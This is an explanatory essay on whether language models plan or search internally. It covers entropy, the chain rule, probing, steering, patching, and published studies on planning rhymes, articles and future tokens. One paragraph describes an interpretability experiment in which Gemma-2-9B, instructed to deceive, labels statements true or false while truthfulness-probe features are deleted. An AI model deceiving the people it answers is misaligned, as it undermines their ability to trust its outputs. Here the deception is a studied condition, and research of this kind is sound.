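# Whether language models search or plan internally, and what output entropy can show about it

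## How a language model produces text, and what entropy is

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write by repeating this step. A program picks the next piece according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Models can produce rhymes and proofs this way, even though both need an ending that fits and the network only outputs probabilities for the next piece. The network might represent the ending early and give higher probability to words that lead to it, it might compare several continuations, or it might do neither and rely on learned patterns in which words follow which. Researchers disagree about how often each of these happens, and partly about what counts as planning.

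Entropy comes up in the dispute because it is easy to compute. It measures how spread out the probabilities are. A high value can suggest that the model is considering many options, but whether it is doing so depends on how it computes the probabilities from the prompt.

### One prompt, from start to finish

Before a language model processes a prompt, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, the words and word pieces that the model reads and writes one at a time. Most tokenizers would split the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" into about eight tokens, one per word, though a rare surname might break into three or four. Every token comes from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The vocabulary of Qwen3.5-27B, a recent open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 248,320 entries, according to *Fine-Tuning Qwen3-27B for C-to-Rust Code Translation* (2026).

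The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training, and passes the eight vectors through a stack of layers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon, a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation, or hidden state. For our eight tokens, Gaperon would compute 256 activations, about a million numbers in all, before generating its first new token.

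Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail. For each position, the attention block combines information from that position and earlier ones, giving some more weight than others. The feed-forward block then transforms each position separately. Both blocks add their results to the position's existing vector instead of overwriting it, so later layers can still use what earlier ones added. In the Dallas prompt, attention can carry information about the city from the seventh position to the eighth, and the feed-forward blocks are a likely place for the model to retrieve facts about it.

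Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the activation at "of" depends only on "The capital of". Only the last position has access to the whole prompt, so the prediction comes from there. The model multiplies the final activation at that position by a large matrix, which yields one score (a logit) for each entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. These numbers are the next-token distribution, and one complete run from tokens to distribution is a forward pass.

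Sampling, a separate step outside the network, then draws one token at random in proportion to the probabilities, say "Austin", and appends it to the text. The next forward pass has nine tokens to process. The activations at the first eight positions stay the same because those positions can't attend to the ninth, but the ninth can attend to all of them. If an activation at an early position represents a word due much later, it can influence the writing in between through this attention. The text and the model's weights completely determine the activations, so anyone with both can recompute them.

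Users can adjust the draw through a setting called temperature, *T*, which divides every score before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token *i* and pᵢ is its probability. Suppose four tokens have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 at temperature 1. These become roughly 0.53, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.03 at temperature 0.5, and 0.33, 0.28, 0.23 and 0.16 at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1. Temperature changes only the final conversion of scores into probabilities, so a user can widen or narrow the distribution without changing the network's activations or scores for a given text.

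The scores come from training. A base model is trained only to predict text. At every position in the training data, an optimiser adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that followed. Alibaba's earlier Qwen3 models were trained on over 30 trillion tokens in 119 languages in their first stage, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), followed by a stage with more science and code and another with long documents. Given a question, a base model may well continue with four more questions, because exam papers list questions one after another. Developers turn it into an assistant by post-training, which is further training on instructions, human preferences or rewards for good answers. Afterwards the probabilities reflect what the later training favoured as well as how such text usually continues, and they are often concentrated on fewer tokens.

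### Entropy

Begin with a single token. If the model gave it probability *p*, its surprisal is −log₂ p: 1 bit for a token with probability one half, 2 bits for one with probability one quarter, nothing at all for a certainty. Entropy is the surprisal one should expect on average when drawing from the distribution:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and tokens with probability zero contribute nothing. For the four probabilities above, the terms are about 0.53, 0.52, 0.46 and 0.33, so the entropy is 1.85 bits. If one token has probability 1, the entropy is 0. Four equally likely tokens give 2 bits, the maximum for four options, and the maximum for a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens is just under 18 bits. Some papers use natural logarithms and report entropy in nats, so 1.85 bits becomes 1.28 nats. Entropy rises with temperature. The same four scores give about 1.56 bits at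 temperature 0.5 and 1.96 bits at temperature 2.

Entropy depends only on the tokens' probabilities, not on their meaning or whether they are correct. An even split between "big" and "large" has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does an even split between "yes" and "no", although the first choice hardly matters and the second may decide the whole answer. Suppose the four tokens are candidate answers and the one with probability 0.1 is correct. If the most likely token, which is wrong, rises to 0.97 and the other three fall to 0.01 each, entropy drops from 1.85 bits to about 0.24 while the correct answer becomes ten times less likely. In *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) prove that a fall in a model's uncertainty about the answer does not by itself imply that the correct answer has become more likely. Training has to provide some further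 link between the two.

So far this is the entropy of one step. A text has many, and the chain rule connects them. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and averaging over all the texts the model might write gives

H(X₁, …, Xₙ) = H(X₁) + H(X₂ | X₁) + … + H(Xₙ | X₁, …, Xₙ₋₁)

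where Xₖ is the token at step *k*. In words, the entropy of the whole text is the sum of the expected entropies of its steps. "Expected" is needed because the entropy of a later step depends on which tokens came before it.

For example, suppose a model starts its reply with "Yes" or "Perhaps", each with probability ½. "Yes" is always followed by a full stop, while "Perhaps" is followed by one of four equally likely tokens. The first token has an entropy of 1 bit. The second has an entropy of 0 bits after "Yes" and 2 bits after "Perhaps", so its expected entropy is 1 bit and the two-token reply has 2 bits in total. Calculating the entropy from the five possible replies gives the same answer. One reply has probability ½ and the other four have probability ⅛ each, so the entropy is ½ × 1 + 4 × ⅛ × 3 = 2 bits.

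Real text has too many possible continuations to list. With Qwen3.5's vocabulary, there are about 62 billion continuations of just two tokens. The chain rule makes it possible to estimate the entropy of whole texts by having the model write many of them, adding up the entropies of the next-token distributions in each text, and averaging the totals. The rule also shows that the entropy at one step can be a poor guide to the entropy of the rest of the text. A model that starts every story with "Once" has zero entropy at the first token but may have hundreds of bits of entropy over the rest of the story.

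### Reading activations, changing them, watching the output

Researchers often start studying a model's internals with probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a piece of information from activations. To test whether the activation at "Dallas" contains the state, one would collect activations for many American cities, label each with its state, train the probe on some of the cities and try it on the others. Most probes are linear, meaning that they multiply the activation by a matrix and add a constant. Researchers keep them simple because a powerful enough classifier can work out the answer itself from other information in the activation, or exploit noise, which makes its success weaker evidence about the model. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also recommend training the same probe on random labels as a control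 and seeing how much better it does on the real ones.

Probes regularly recover information that a model's output doesn't show. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists examples including the grammatical tree of a sentence and, in some cases where a model made up an answer, the correct answer.

Changing an activation and letting the forward pass continue gives stronger evidence. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activation, often a multiple of the difference between the average activation over texts that have some quality and the average over texts that lack it. Patching replaces the activation with the corresponding one from a different input. For example, one could run the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, save the activation at the city's name, insert it into the Dallas run, and check whether "Sacramento" becomes more likely relative to "Austin". If it does, something in that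 activation affects the answer.

Moving a whole activation is imprecise because it holds many things at once. Changing single neurons is not much more precise, because they often respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units that each tend to stand for one concept. A common way to find them is to train a transcoder, an auxiliary network that receives the same input as a feed-forward block and learns to reproduce the block's output through a wide layer. The units in this layer are the features, and training allows only a few to be active at a time. An experimenter can look up which texts activate a feature, guess what it stands for, then suppress or boost it to test the guess.

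Our prompt is a variant of a question Anthropic asked its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that features for Dallas being in Texas fed into features for Austin being the capital of Texas. When the researchers swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model's answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model combined two facts instead of reciting a stored answer.

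The tools have known defects. Anthropic said the method captures only a fraction of the total computation, even on short prompts. Barez and colleagues cite a test in which transcoders replaced all the feed-forward blocks in an 18-layer model. The model's top prediction stayed the same on only about half of the prompts. They also warn that a steering vector can disturb several features at once and produce the expected behaviour through an unintended mechanism.

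The remaining option is to study only the output, which includes the text, the probabilities and their entropy. Such behavioural experiments need few resources, and those that use only text can be run on models whose activations outsiders can't access. But different computations can produce the same output. For example, a model may answer "Austin" because it first identified the state as Texas or because it had memorised the answer to the question.

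### Readable does not mean used

A successful probe shows that information is present in an activation, but not that later layers use it. The experimenter chose the property and the optimiser found a direction that predicts it, and neither step tests whether the model uses that direction. The information may be left over from earlier processing, or may merely correlate with something the model does use.

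In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks, of a type older than today's language models, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still told past from present with about 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and it did no better on a network trained on an equal amount of ordinary data. Much of the tense information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When they started with random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell to about 61%.

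*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in a modern model, Google's Gemma-2-9B. The features that a truthfulness probe weighted most were mostly not the ones that changed the model's answers. The researchers broke the probe's direction down into features, then deleted groups of them while the model, under instructions to deceive, labelled statements true or false. Deleting features that ranked high for the probe but not for the model's own output flipped 6% of the answers. Deleting features that ranked high for both flipped between 13% and 27%, depending on how many were deleted, and deleting random features flipped 1%. The contrast weakened when the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested on the rest (12% against 8.5%), so the difference is one of degree.

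A model may still use a piece of information even if deleting it does not hurt the model's performance. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), small models trained on nested brackets encoded the nesting depth in a readable form, and removing it from the main activations did not reduce their accuracy on the harder tests. Yet interventions inside the attention mechanism showed that the same directions helped determine where attention went. *Refit the Probe* (2026) found a more basic problem with deleting a single direction, since a new probe can often recover the information. When the experimenters erased the whole subspace, so that no linear probe could read the property, the models' performance did suffer.

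## Why a spread of likely next words is not a search

A next-token distribution is the result of a process, and the same distribution can come from search, planning or something much simpler. In computer science, search means generating candidates, evaluating them and selecting among them. A chess program searches when it lists the legal moves, works out where each one leads and plays the one with the best score. Planning means representing a later output and choosing earlier outputs that lead to it. Either can happen without the other. A poet who knows from the start that a line will end in "rabbit" and writes toward that word is planning, even if they never considered another ending. A program that tries "a" and "an" and keeps whichever is more common after the previous word is searching but not planning, because it doesn't look ahead.

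*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses the unfinished sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" to test whether models fit an article to a noun they have not yet written. Suppose the next two tokens will be an article and a noun, and the noun will be "accountant" with probability 0.6, "bookkeeper" with probability 0.3 or "auditor" with probability 0.1. (These numbers are invented, and they ignore continuations such as "a certified accountant".) "Accountant" and "auditor" need "an", so "an" has probability 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 and "a" has probability 0.3. The entropy of the next token is 0.88 bits.

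Every next-token probability is a sum of this kind:

P(x | text so far) = Σ P(c | text so far), over all continuations c that begin with x

The equation holds for any consistent set of probabilities, however a model arrived at them. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that any distribution over documents can be described by the probabilities of either whole documents or next tokens. The two descriptions contain the same information. In that sense, every next-token distribution is about the future, but the equation doesn't imply that the model added up the probabilities of possible futures to produce it.

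### Three mechanisms with the same output

Three quite different mechanisms could produce the 0.7 and 0.3.

The simplest way to produce a spread of likely next words is with a stored table of word statistics. If phrases like the current one were followed by "an" 70% of the time and "a" 30% of the time in the training text, the table holds those two numbers and has no entry for any noun.

A network might instead represent the likely nouns. For example, the activation at "is" could contain features for "accountant", "bookkeeper" and "auditor", with strengths in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1. Later layers would add up the strengths of the nouns that start with a vowel sound and raise the score of "an" accordingly. The network would represent all three nouns at once, without trying them out or rejecting any.

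Or the network might generate five occupations related to records: accountant, bookkeeper, auditor, librarian and historian. It would then score each one against the phrase "financial records" and drop librarian and historian, leaving accountant with 6, bookkeeper with 3 and auditor with 1. Finally, it would add up the scores of the words that take "an" and of those that take "a", and divide each total by ten.

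Only the candidate procedure is a search. The noun representation is planning if the same features that favour "an" also produce the noun later. The table is neither search nor planning. All three give "an" a probability of 0.7 and "a" a probability of 0.3, so the entropy is 0.88 bits in each case. We therefore can't distinguish them by entropy, the probability of the top token, the gap between the top two, or any other statistic of the distribution.

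An intervention can distinguish the table from the other two mechanisms. If "accountant" is deleted from the computation, the table's output stays at 0.7 and 0.3, because the table has no entry for that word. In the other two mechanisms, "bookkeeper" and "auditor" remain with weights of 3 and 1, so the output changes to 0.25 for "an" and 0.75 for "a". The more likely article has changed, but entropy has fallen only from 0.88 to 0.81 bits. Experiments on articles in real models do something close to this deletion. It would still not distinguish the noun representation from the candidate procedure, because both respond in the same way. That would require evidence of the procedure's stages, for example that "librarian" was active in an early layer and that its low score caused a later layer to drop it.

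High and low entropy can each occur with or without a search:

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| **High entropy** | The stored table gives "an" 0.7 and "a" 0.3 (0.88 bits) | The candidate procedure keeps three nouns and passes on their scores (0.88 bits) |
| **Low entropy** | After "Someone who treats teeth is", the stored table gives "a" 0.99, because "dentist" nearly always follows (0.08 bits) | The candidate procedure keeps only the best noun, "accountant", and gives "an" probability 1 (0 bits) |

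A search often lowers entropy because selection discards options, but the amount depends on how many options survive. Setting the temperature to 0.5 also lowers the article's entropy, from 0.88 to 0.62 bits, without any search.

*Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (Du, Mei and Eisner, 2023) describes a model that explicitly generates possible futures. Before each token, an ordinary model writes several continuations, and further layers attend to all of them while predicting that token. On logic puzzles, where the model had to predict true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions, a version with three ordinary layers and one lookahead layer predicted 88.9% of the values correctly. An ordinary model scored 87.8% with four layers and 88.6% with five. On some tasks, the lookahead model seemed to benefit from the extra computation without using what the continuations contained.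 Generating candidates is therefore not enough for a search, even in a model designed to generate them. A search also has to evaluate the candidates, and the evaluation has to affect the output.

*Thinking into the Future* (2026) describes a model that feeds its own activations back into the network for several steps before certain tokens. Training pushes those steps to match the tokens that actually came next. The model beat ordinary models on mazes and Sudoku. But each training example supplies only one correct continuation, so the method trains the model to forecast, and it remains unclear whether the model also compares alternatives. An ordinary forward pass has no such loop. It could still compare candidates within its layers, and a single activation might hold several search paths at once, but nobody could tell from the output probabilities.

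### What researchers count as planning

The most lenient test in use comes from *Parascopes* by Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025). On their definition, a model plans at some scale, such as the paragraph, if a decoder can recover information about content at that scale from the activations before the model writes it. They call this the Decodability Hypothesis and deliberately leave the mechanism open. They concede that a complex decoder, like any powerful probe, may seem to find a plan the model doesn't have, and that a decoder may miss a plan that exists.

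Hanna and Ameisen think the decoding test counts too much as planning. Their counterexample is a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe on the activation at "6" could probably predict the next dozen numbers, so by this test the model plans far ahead, even though it only needs to add two to the last number.

They propose two causal conditions instead, both of which must hold. In forward planning, the model represents a token or concept, and that representation causes it to write the token or concept at least two positions later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that suits the planned word. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may well represent "Austin" by the time it reaches "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. That satisfies only the forward condition, because "is" would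 follow "Texas" whatever the capital was called. Writing "an" before "accountant" could also satisfy the backward condition, because the article depends on the noun.

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) define planning slightly differently. In forward planning, a model creates early representations that encode properties of later "goal" tokens. In backward planning, it uses those representations to generate the tokens in between. Planning is implicit if the representations are activations, and explicit if they are part of the output, such as a written outline. Only successful planning requires a causal effect, in which the early representations help to produce the goal and the tokens in between make it more likely. So Maar and colleagues could speak of forward planning that fails, whereas Hanna and Ameisen would not call it planning.

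*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) defines planning in a way that a program can largely check. To count as planning, a feature must promote some later token, and subtracting the feature early on must change the next token, change at least one token between that one and the later one, and remove the later token from the output. If the feature matters only just before the model writes the later token, the paper calls it improvisation. It labels some cases "can't say", such as when the later token already appears in the prompt. Read literally, the definition excludes "an accountant", because no token comes between the article and the noun.

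The table shows how these definitions apply to three cases, assuming that the counting model only adds two to the last number, that "Austin" is represented early but has no effect on "is", and that a representation of "accountant" raises the probability of "an" and then produces the noun.

| Definition | 0, 2, 4, 6 | "Austin" after "Texas is" | "accountant" after "an" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pochinkov and colleagues | Planning | Planning | Planning |
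| Maar and colleagues, forward planning | Arguable | Planning | Planning |
| Maar and colleagues, successful planning | No | No | Planning |
| Hanna and Ameisen | No | No | Planning |
| Nainani and colleagues | No | No | No, as nothing stands in between |

Causal tests can also go wrong on the counting model. If an experimenter replaced the activations at "6" with those from a run that had reached "16", the model would write 18 and 20 instead of 8 and 10. Both the later number and the one leading up to it would change, which looks like forward and backward planning together. But the intervention would have changed the model's record of its place in the sequence, and the new numbers would follow from that one step at a time. To show planning, the experimenter would have to change a representation of "10" while leaving the representation of "6" alone, and then find that "8" changed. Even a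 feature that promotes "10" might represent even numbers in general. Nainani and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are not exhaustive.

Planning comes in degrees, though all these definitions give only a yes or a no. A plan may reach two tokens ahead or two pages, and it may specify a word, a rhyme sound or only a topic. A model may keep several options open or have just one, in which case there is nothing to search. The steps may depend on one another in a long chain, and the model may stick to a plan or revise it at every token. The accountant example is close to the easiest case, because it involves a specific noun two tokens away and a single word that has to agree with it. A model might plan the next phrase without planning the end of the line, so passing this test doesn't show that it plans the next sentence.

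### Chance and commitment

The text so far determines the model's activations, and chance enters only when tokens are sampled. This limits how much a representation at one position can determine about the text that follows.

Suppose a model has to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Over many runs from this prefix, its second line ends in "rabbit" half the time and in "habit" the other half. The activations over the prefix are identical in every run, apart from hardware rounding errors, so they can't have settled which word a run will end in. The runs diverge only when the sampler draws different tokens.

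The model may still represent both words. In Anthropic's experiment on a version of this couplet, as recounted by Nainani and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for "rabbit" and "habit" active before it began the second line. By default it ended the line with "like a starving rabbit", but when the experimenters suppressed the "rabbit" features, it wrote "a powerful habit" instead. This is good evidence that the "rabbit" features influenced the ending, but it doesn't settle whether the model had already committed to one, because a representation can make an ending more likely without excluding the alternative.

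A model could commit to a rhyme while writing the line. Suppose it has written "His hunger was" and gives "like" and "a" a probability of one half each. The line ends in "rabbit" with probability 0.9 after "like" and 0.1 after "a". Before the next token is drawn, the probability of "rabbit" is ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5, and the entropy of the ending is 1 bit. After either token is drawn, the entropy is 0.47 bits, so the random choice of one ordinary word has removed more than half the uncertainty about the rhyme.

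Something similar happens with the article. Before the sampler draws it, the entropy of the noun is 1.30 bits. If the sampler draws "a", only "bookkeeper" fits and the entropy falls to 0. If it draws "an", the probability of "accountant" rises to 0.86 and that of "auditor" to 0.14, leaving 0.59 bits. On average the draw removes 0.88 bits, which is the entropy of the article itself. In a model that represents the likely nouns, the nouns set the probabilities of the articles, and the article drawn then limits which nouns can follow. If the sampler draws "a", the model writes "bookkeeper", even though "accountant" was twice as likely before the draw.

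An ending that never varies may still be unplanned. At a temperature near zero, every run produces the same text, so the prefix determines the rhyme as it does every other token, just as "6" determines "10" for the counting model. A model could choose the rhyme only when it reaches the last word, based on the sounds and topics in the text, and still choose the same one every time. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) lists this among the possible interpretations of its results on rhyming in small open models.

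### Does accurate prediction require computing futures?

A serious objection is that a model that consistently gets the probability of "an" right must somehow be working out what could follow, because the correct probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the continuations that begin with "an". If so, the stored table is only a thought experiment that no real model resembles.

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, give the objection a precise form. They compare next-token models with energy-based models, which assign a score to each whole text and so take its ending into account from the start. They prove that the two kinds of model match one to one. In the matching next-token model, the score of a token *y* after the text *s* is

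q(s, y) = r(s, y) + V(s, y)

where r is the token's immediate score and V is the logarithm of a sum over everything that could follow it. In the running example, let the articles have no immediate score of their own and let each noun's score be the logarithm of its probability. Then V for "an" is ln(0.6 + 0.1), V for "a" is ln 0.3, and the softmax turns these back into 0.7 and 0.3. A perfect next-token predictor thus has the value of the future built into its scores. Blondel and colleagues conclude that where training on next tokens fails to produce foresight, the reason is that training fell short of the optimum or that the network could not represent it, and they see no defect in the objective itself.

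But the theorem concerns which scores are correct, and a model can have the correct scores without calculating them afresh. Du and colleagues note that someone acting towards a goal may plan ahead at each step, or may consult a large table or a trained network that in effect stores the results of planning. They compare planning to ordinary chess, and using stored results to speed chess, where players have no time to work out the consequences and rely on what they have learned. A language model might likewise have learned from thousands of sentences that "an" suits descriptions of accountants, without ever forming a representation of the noun. This would not require storing sentences word for word, since a trained network can apply what it has learned to sentences it has never seen.

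Even a model that calculates the sum need not be searching. The method in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (2025) runs the language model once on the text so far and passes the result to a hidden Markov model. The structure of this simple statistical model allows it to add up all continuations together, without generating or rejecting any one of them.

The objection still has force because storage has limits. According to *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (2020), the computation a standard language model does for each token grows only polynomially with the length of the text. Some distributions have next-token probabilities that are too hard to compute within that limit, however much training data is available. Du and colleagues add that a table could replace the missing computation only by growing enormously. Maar and colleagues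 reply to a related argument from sceptics, that a system which takes constant time per token can't be reasoning in any principled way. They say a rhyme needs only limited, rule-of-thumb planning of the kind people do when they speak.

We can't tell from theory which of the two a trained model will use. Cao and Vempala prove that minimising next-token loss in a recurrent network, an older type of language model, can make its text indistinguishable from the training text to any checker of limited size that looks at *k* tokens at a time. Next-token training alone can therefore produce coherence over many tokens. Their proof takes a model whose text such a checker could distinguish and improves it. The improved model computes its next-token probabilities by reweighting all possible strings of *k* tokens, so the network in the proof does go through the possible continuations, but its running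 time grows extremely fast as *k* increases. A trained network has to work with far less computation, and the theorem doesn't show how it could.

The argument from accuracy is therefore weak for common phrases and stronger for new problems. To complete "Nine plus nine makes" correctly, a model has to work out the sum or, as the LessWrong post *next token prediction is a misleading term* concedes, at least have memorised it. If no one has written down the sum of two nine-digit numbers before, the model has to calculate it, but addition doesn't involve comparing candidate answers. For evidence of search, one would want a problem that a model can't have memorised and can't solve without trying alternatives, and evidence from its activations that it tried them.

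Cao and Vempala give an extreme example, the prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A program can produce endless correct sentences like this by picking the primes first and multiplying them. A model that reads from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it, which no known method can do efficiently for large enough numbers. Entropy is especially misleading here. A program that found the factors would put all its probability on the correct next digit. A model that can't find them does best to spread its probability over many digits, so its entropy is high even though no search took place.

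## Reading later words from earlier activations

Theory does not settle whether a trained model works out anything about later tokens before it reaches them, so researchers have looked for information about those tokens in the model's earlier activations, and have usually found some. A decoder can often use these activations to guess the token after next, the subject of the next paragraph, or the animal that will appear in a story. The model does not necessarily use this information when it writes, and a direct test on the story animals suggests that it mostly does not.

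### Why next-token training can reward preparation

Pretraining can teach a model to store information for later tokens, even though each prediction is scored only on the next token. The optimiser lowers the sum of the losses at all positions in a training text, where the loss at a position is the surprisal of the token that actually followed. Later positions attend to earlier ones, so the loss at position 12 depends partly on what the network computed at position 8. The optimiser therefore adjusts the computation at position 8 to improve the predictions at both positions.

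Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, show this by treating the network as if it had a separate copy of the weights at each position. If θᵢ is the copy at position *i* and ℓⱼ is the loss at position *j*, the gradient, from which the optimiser works out how to change the weights, is

∇L = Σ ∂ℓⱼ / ∂θᵢ, over all pairs of positions with j ≥ i

The terms with j = i improve each position's own prediction, while those with j > i adjust the computation at an earlier position to improve a later prediction. A text of 64 tokens has 64 terms with j = i and 2,016 with j > i, although many of the latter may be close to zero.

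An activation could come to hold information that helps predict later tokens in two ways. In pre-caching, the model computes something for the sake of a later token, even though it doesn't help predict the next one. With breadcrumbs, the features that help most with the next token also happen to help later. For example, in the couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the token after "it" is probably a comma or a line break. If the model already represents words that rhyme with "grab it" at that point, it is pre-caching. A representation of the carrot as food, which helps predict "grab" and later makes "rabbit" more likely, would be a breadcrumb. A probe could find information about "rabbit" in either case, so probing alone can't distinguish the two.

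### Training without the later losses

Wu and colleagues therefore compared ordinary training with a "myopic" version that drops the terms with j > i. Position 12 can still attend to position 8 and use the information there, but its loss no longer changes the computation at position 8. A myopic network can still leave breadcrumbs, but its training doesn't reward pre-caching. Its extra loss compared with ordinary training, which they call the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching helps.

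They began with an artificial task that all but requires it. At each position, a two-layer network reads a random number xₙ and a switch. If the switch is off, the network has to output xₙ. If the switch is on, which happens with probability *p*, it has to output

sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)

It is hard for a single layer to compute ten sines when they are needed, and much easier to compute the sine of each number as it arrives and add up the stored values later. Ordinary training produced this solution, but myopic training did not. At *p* = 0.3, the loss, scaled by *p*, was 0.003 with ordinary training and 1.03 with myopic training, compared with 1.26 for a network that always outputs zero. Even at *p* = 0.01, the network with ordinary training reached 0.096, although it never uses about 90% of the sines it stores.

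A linear probe could read the sine of the current number from the activations after the first layer. A number and its sine at this frequency have almost no linear relationship, so the probe could not have computed the sine from the number. This makes the result unusually good evidence from a probe. Wu and colleagues also found signs of pre-caching in multiplication, where ordinary networks seemed to compute during filler tokens that carry no information.

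The gap between ordinary and myopic training was much smaller on language. The researchers trained networks with the design of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, a 2019 model, from scratch on 64-token texts. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic network kept about 94% of the benefit of context with no training signal to prepare for later tokens. It did better than the ordinary network at the start of a text, where it could devote all its computation to the next token, but fell behind as the text grew longer.

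A second experiment used versions of Pythia, a family of open models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the gap widened with model size. Wu and colleagues concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what small language models do and that pre-caching matters more in larger ones. But they started from existing Pythia models, because they didn't have enough data to train the larger ones from scratch. Those models may already have relied on pre-caching, in which case part of the gap comes from having to unlearn it. And 2.8 billion parameters is very small by the standards of 2026, so the experiment can't show how much pre-caching happens in current models.

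Later work has not settled the balance between predicting the next token and storing information for later ones. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) treats these two jobs as being in tension and assigns them to separate tokens. This did better at every model size tested than two variants with the same extra computation but no separation, which suggests that using the same token for both jobs hurts performance.

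On the other hand, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) finds more support for breadcrumbs in Google's Gemma 2. The researchers trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places ahead from the current activation, then checked which features the map relied on. Features that Gemma had pre-cached contributed less than features that served the next token directly. The researchers take this as strong evidence that looking ahead comes from overlap between the features needed at different positions and involves no implicit planning.

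I think the evidence for breadcrumbs is fair, but the step to "no planning" does not follow.

A few features that are active only before a rhyme would barely affect a correlation across all features. Pre-caching also differs from planning. The network that stores sines is pre-caching, but it represents an ingredient of a later output, not the output itself. Conversely, a feature for "accountant" that raises the probability of "an" helps with the next token, so it is not pure pre-caching, yet it can meet both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for planning.

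### How much later text a decoder can recover

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, asked what a single activation in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, contains about the tokens after the next one. For example, the model should continue "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City", and they asked whether the activation at "in" already contains "York". One of their methods was a linear probe. In another, they moved the activation into a run of the same model on an unrelated prompt and let that run continue. This second method worked best when the prompt consisted of ten vectors trained to bring out the information, instead of ordinary words.

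The trained prompt recovered the token after next about 48% of the time, compared with about a quarter of the time for linear probes at the same layer and 20% for guessing from statistics on pairs of neighbouring tokens. The best results came from the middle layers, whereas the next token is easiest to read at the last layer.

The 48% accuracy somewhat overstates how much a single activation reveals about later words. Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which leaves out much of the hardest text. In their formulas, the trained prompt is also followed by the tokens in between, so the model has already read "New" when it has to predict "York". Accuracy also rose with the model's confidence in its next token, from 26% when confidence was below 30% to 95% when it was above 90%. When entropy was low for one token, the token after it was thus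 easier to decode, perhaps because the model was often in the middle of a familiar phrase. Multi-token names don't account for the result, though, as accuracy on those was slightly lower, at 44%.

Pochinkov and colleagues tried to recover whole paragraphs from the activations of Llama 3.2, an open model with 3 billion parameters, at the blank line before each paragraph. Their first decoder copies these activations into a run with an otherwise blank prompt and lets the model write. The second uses a linear map to turn the activations into a vector, which a separate network converts to text. For comparison, they also had the model write from a blank prompt plus the first few tokens of the real paragraph. The table gives the average similarity in meaning to the real paragraph, where 1 is the maximum.

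| What the decoder or model received | Similarity |
|---|---|
| A blank prompt | 0.20 |
| The activations, copied into a blank prompt | 0.43 |
| The first five tokens of the paragraph | 0.50 |
| The activations, through the linear map | 0.55 |
| The original prompt and all earlier paragraphs | 0.82 |

This is the basis for the claim that the activations contain the equivalent of five or more tokens of future text. Both methods recovered the subject more often than the details. The linear map produced text in the same or a related field 76% of the time, but matched moderately specific details only 3% of the time. Copying the activations was less reliable on the subject (43%) and better on details (15%). When the real paragraph was about identifying migraine triggers, the linear map produced general advice on migraines, and copying the activations produced advice on sleep.

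Decoding an outline of the whole text from the end of the prompt worked less well. An article on *Homo floresiensis*, an extinct human species that stood about three and a half feet tall, came out as "Discovery of small-scale dinosaurs".

In the last row of the table, which matters most for planning, the model reproduces its paragraph much better from the text so far than either decoder does from the activations. The prompts in this experiment listed topics to cover, so the decoders could have recovered many subjects from instructions the model had already read. The run that received five tokens never saw those instructions, so comparing the decoders with that run favors the activations.

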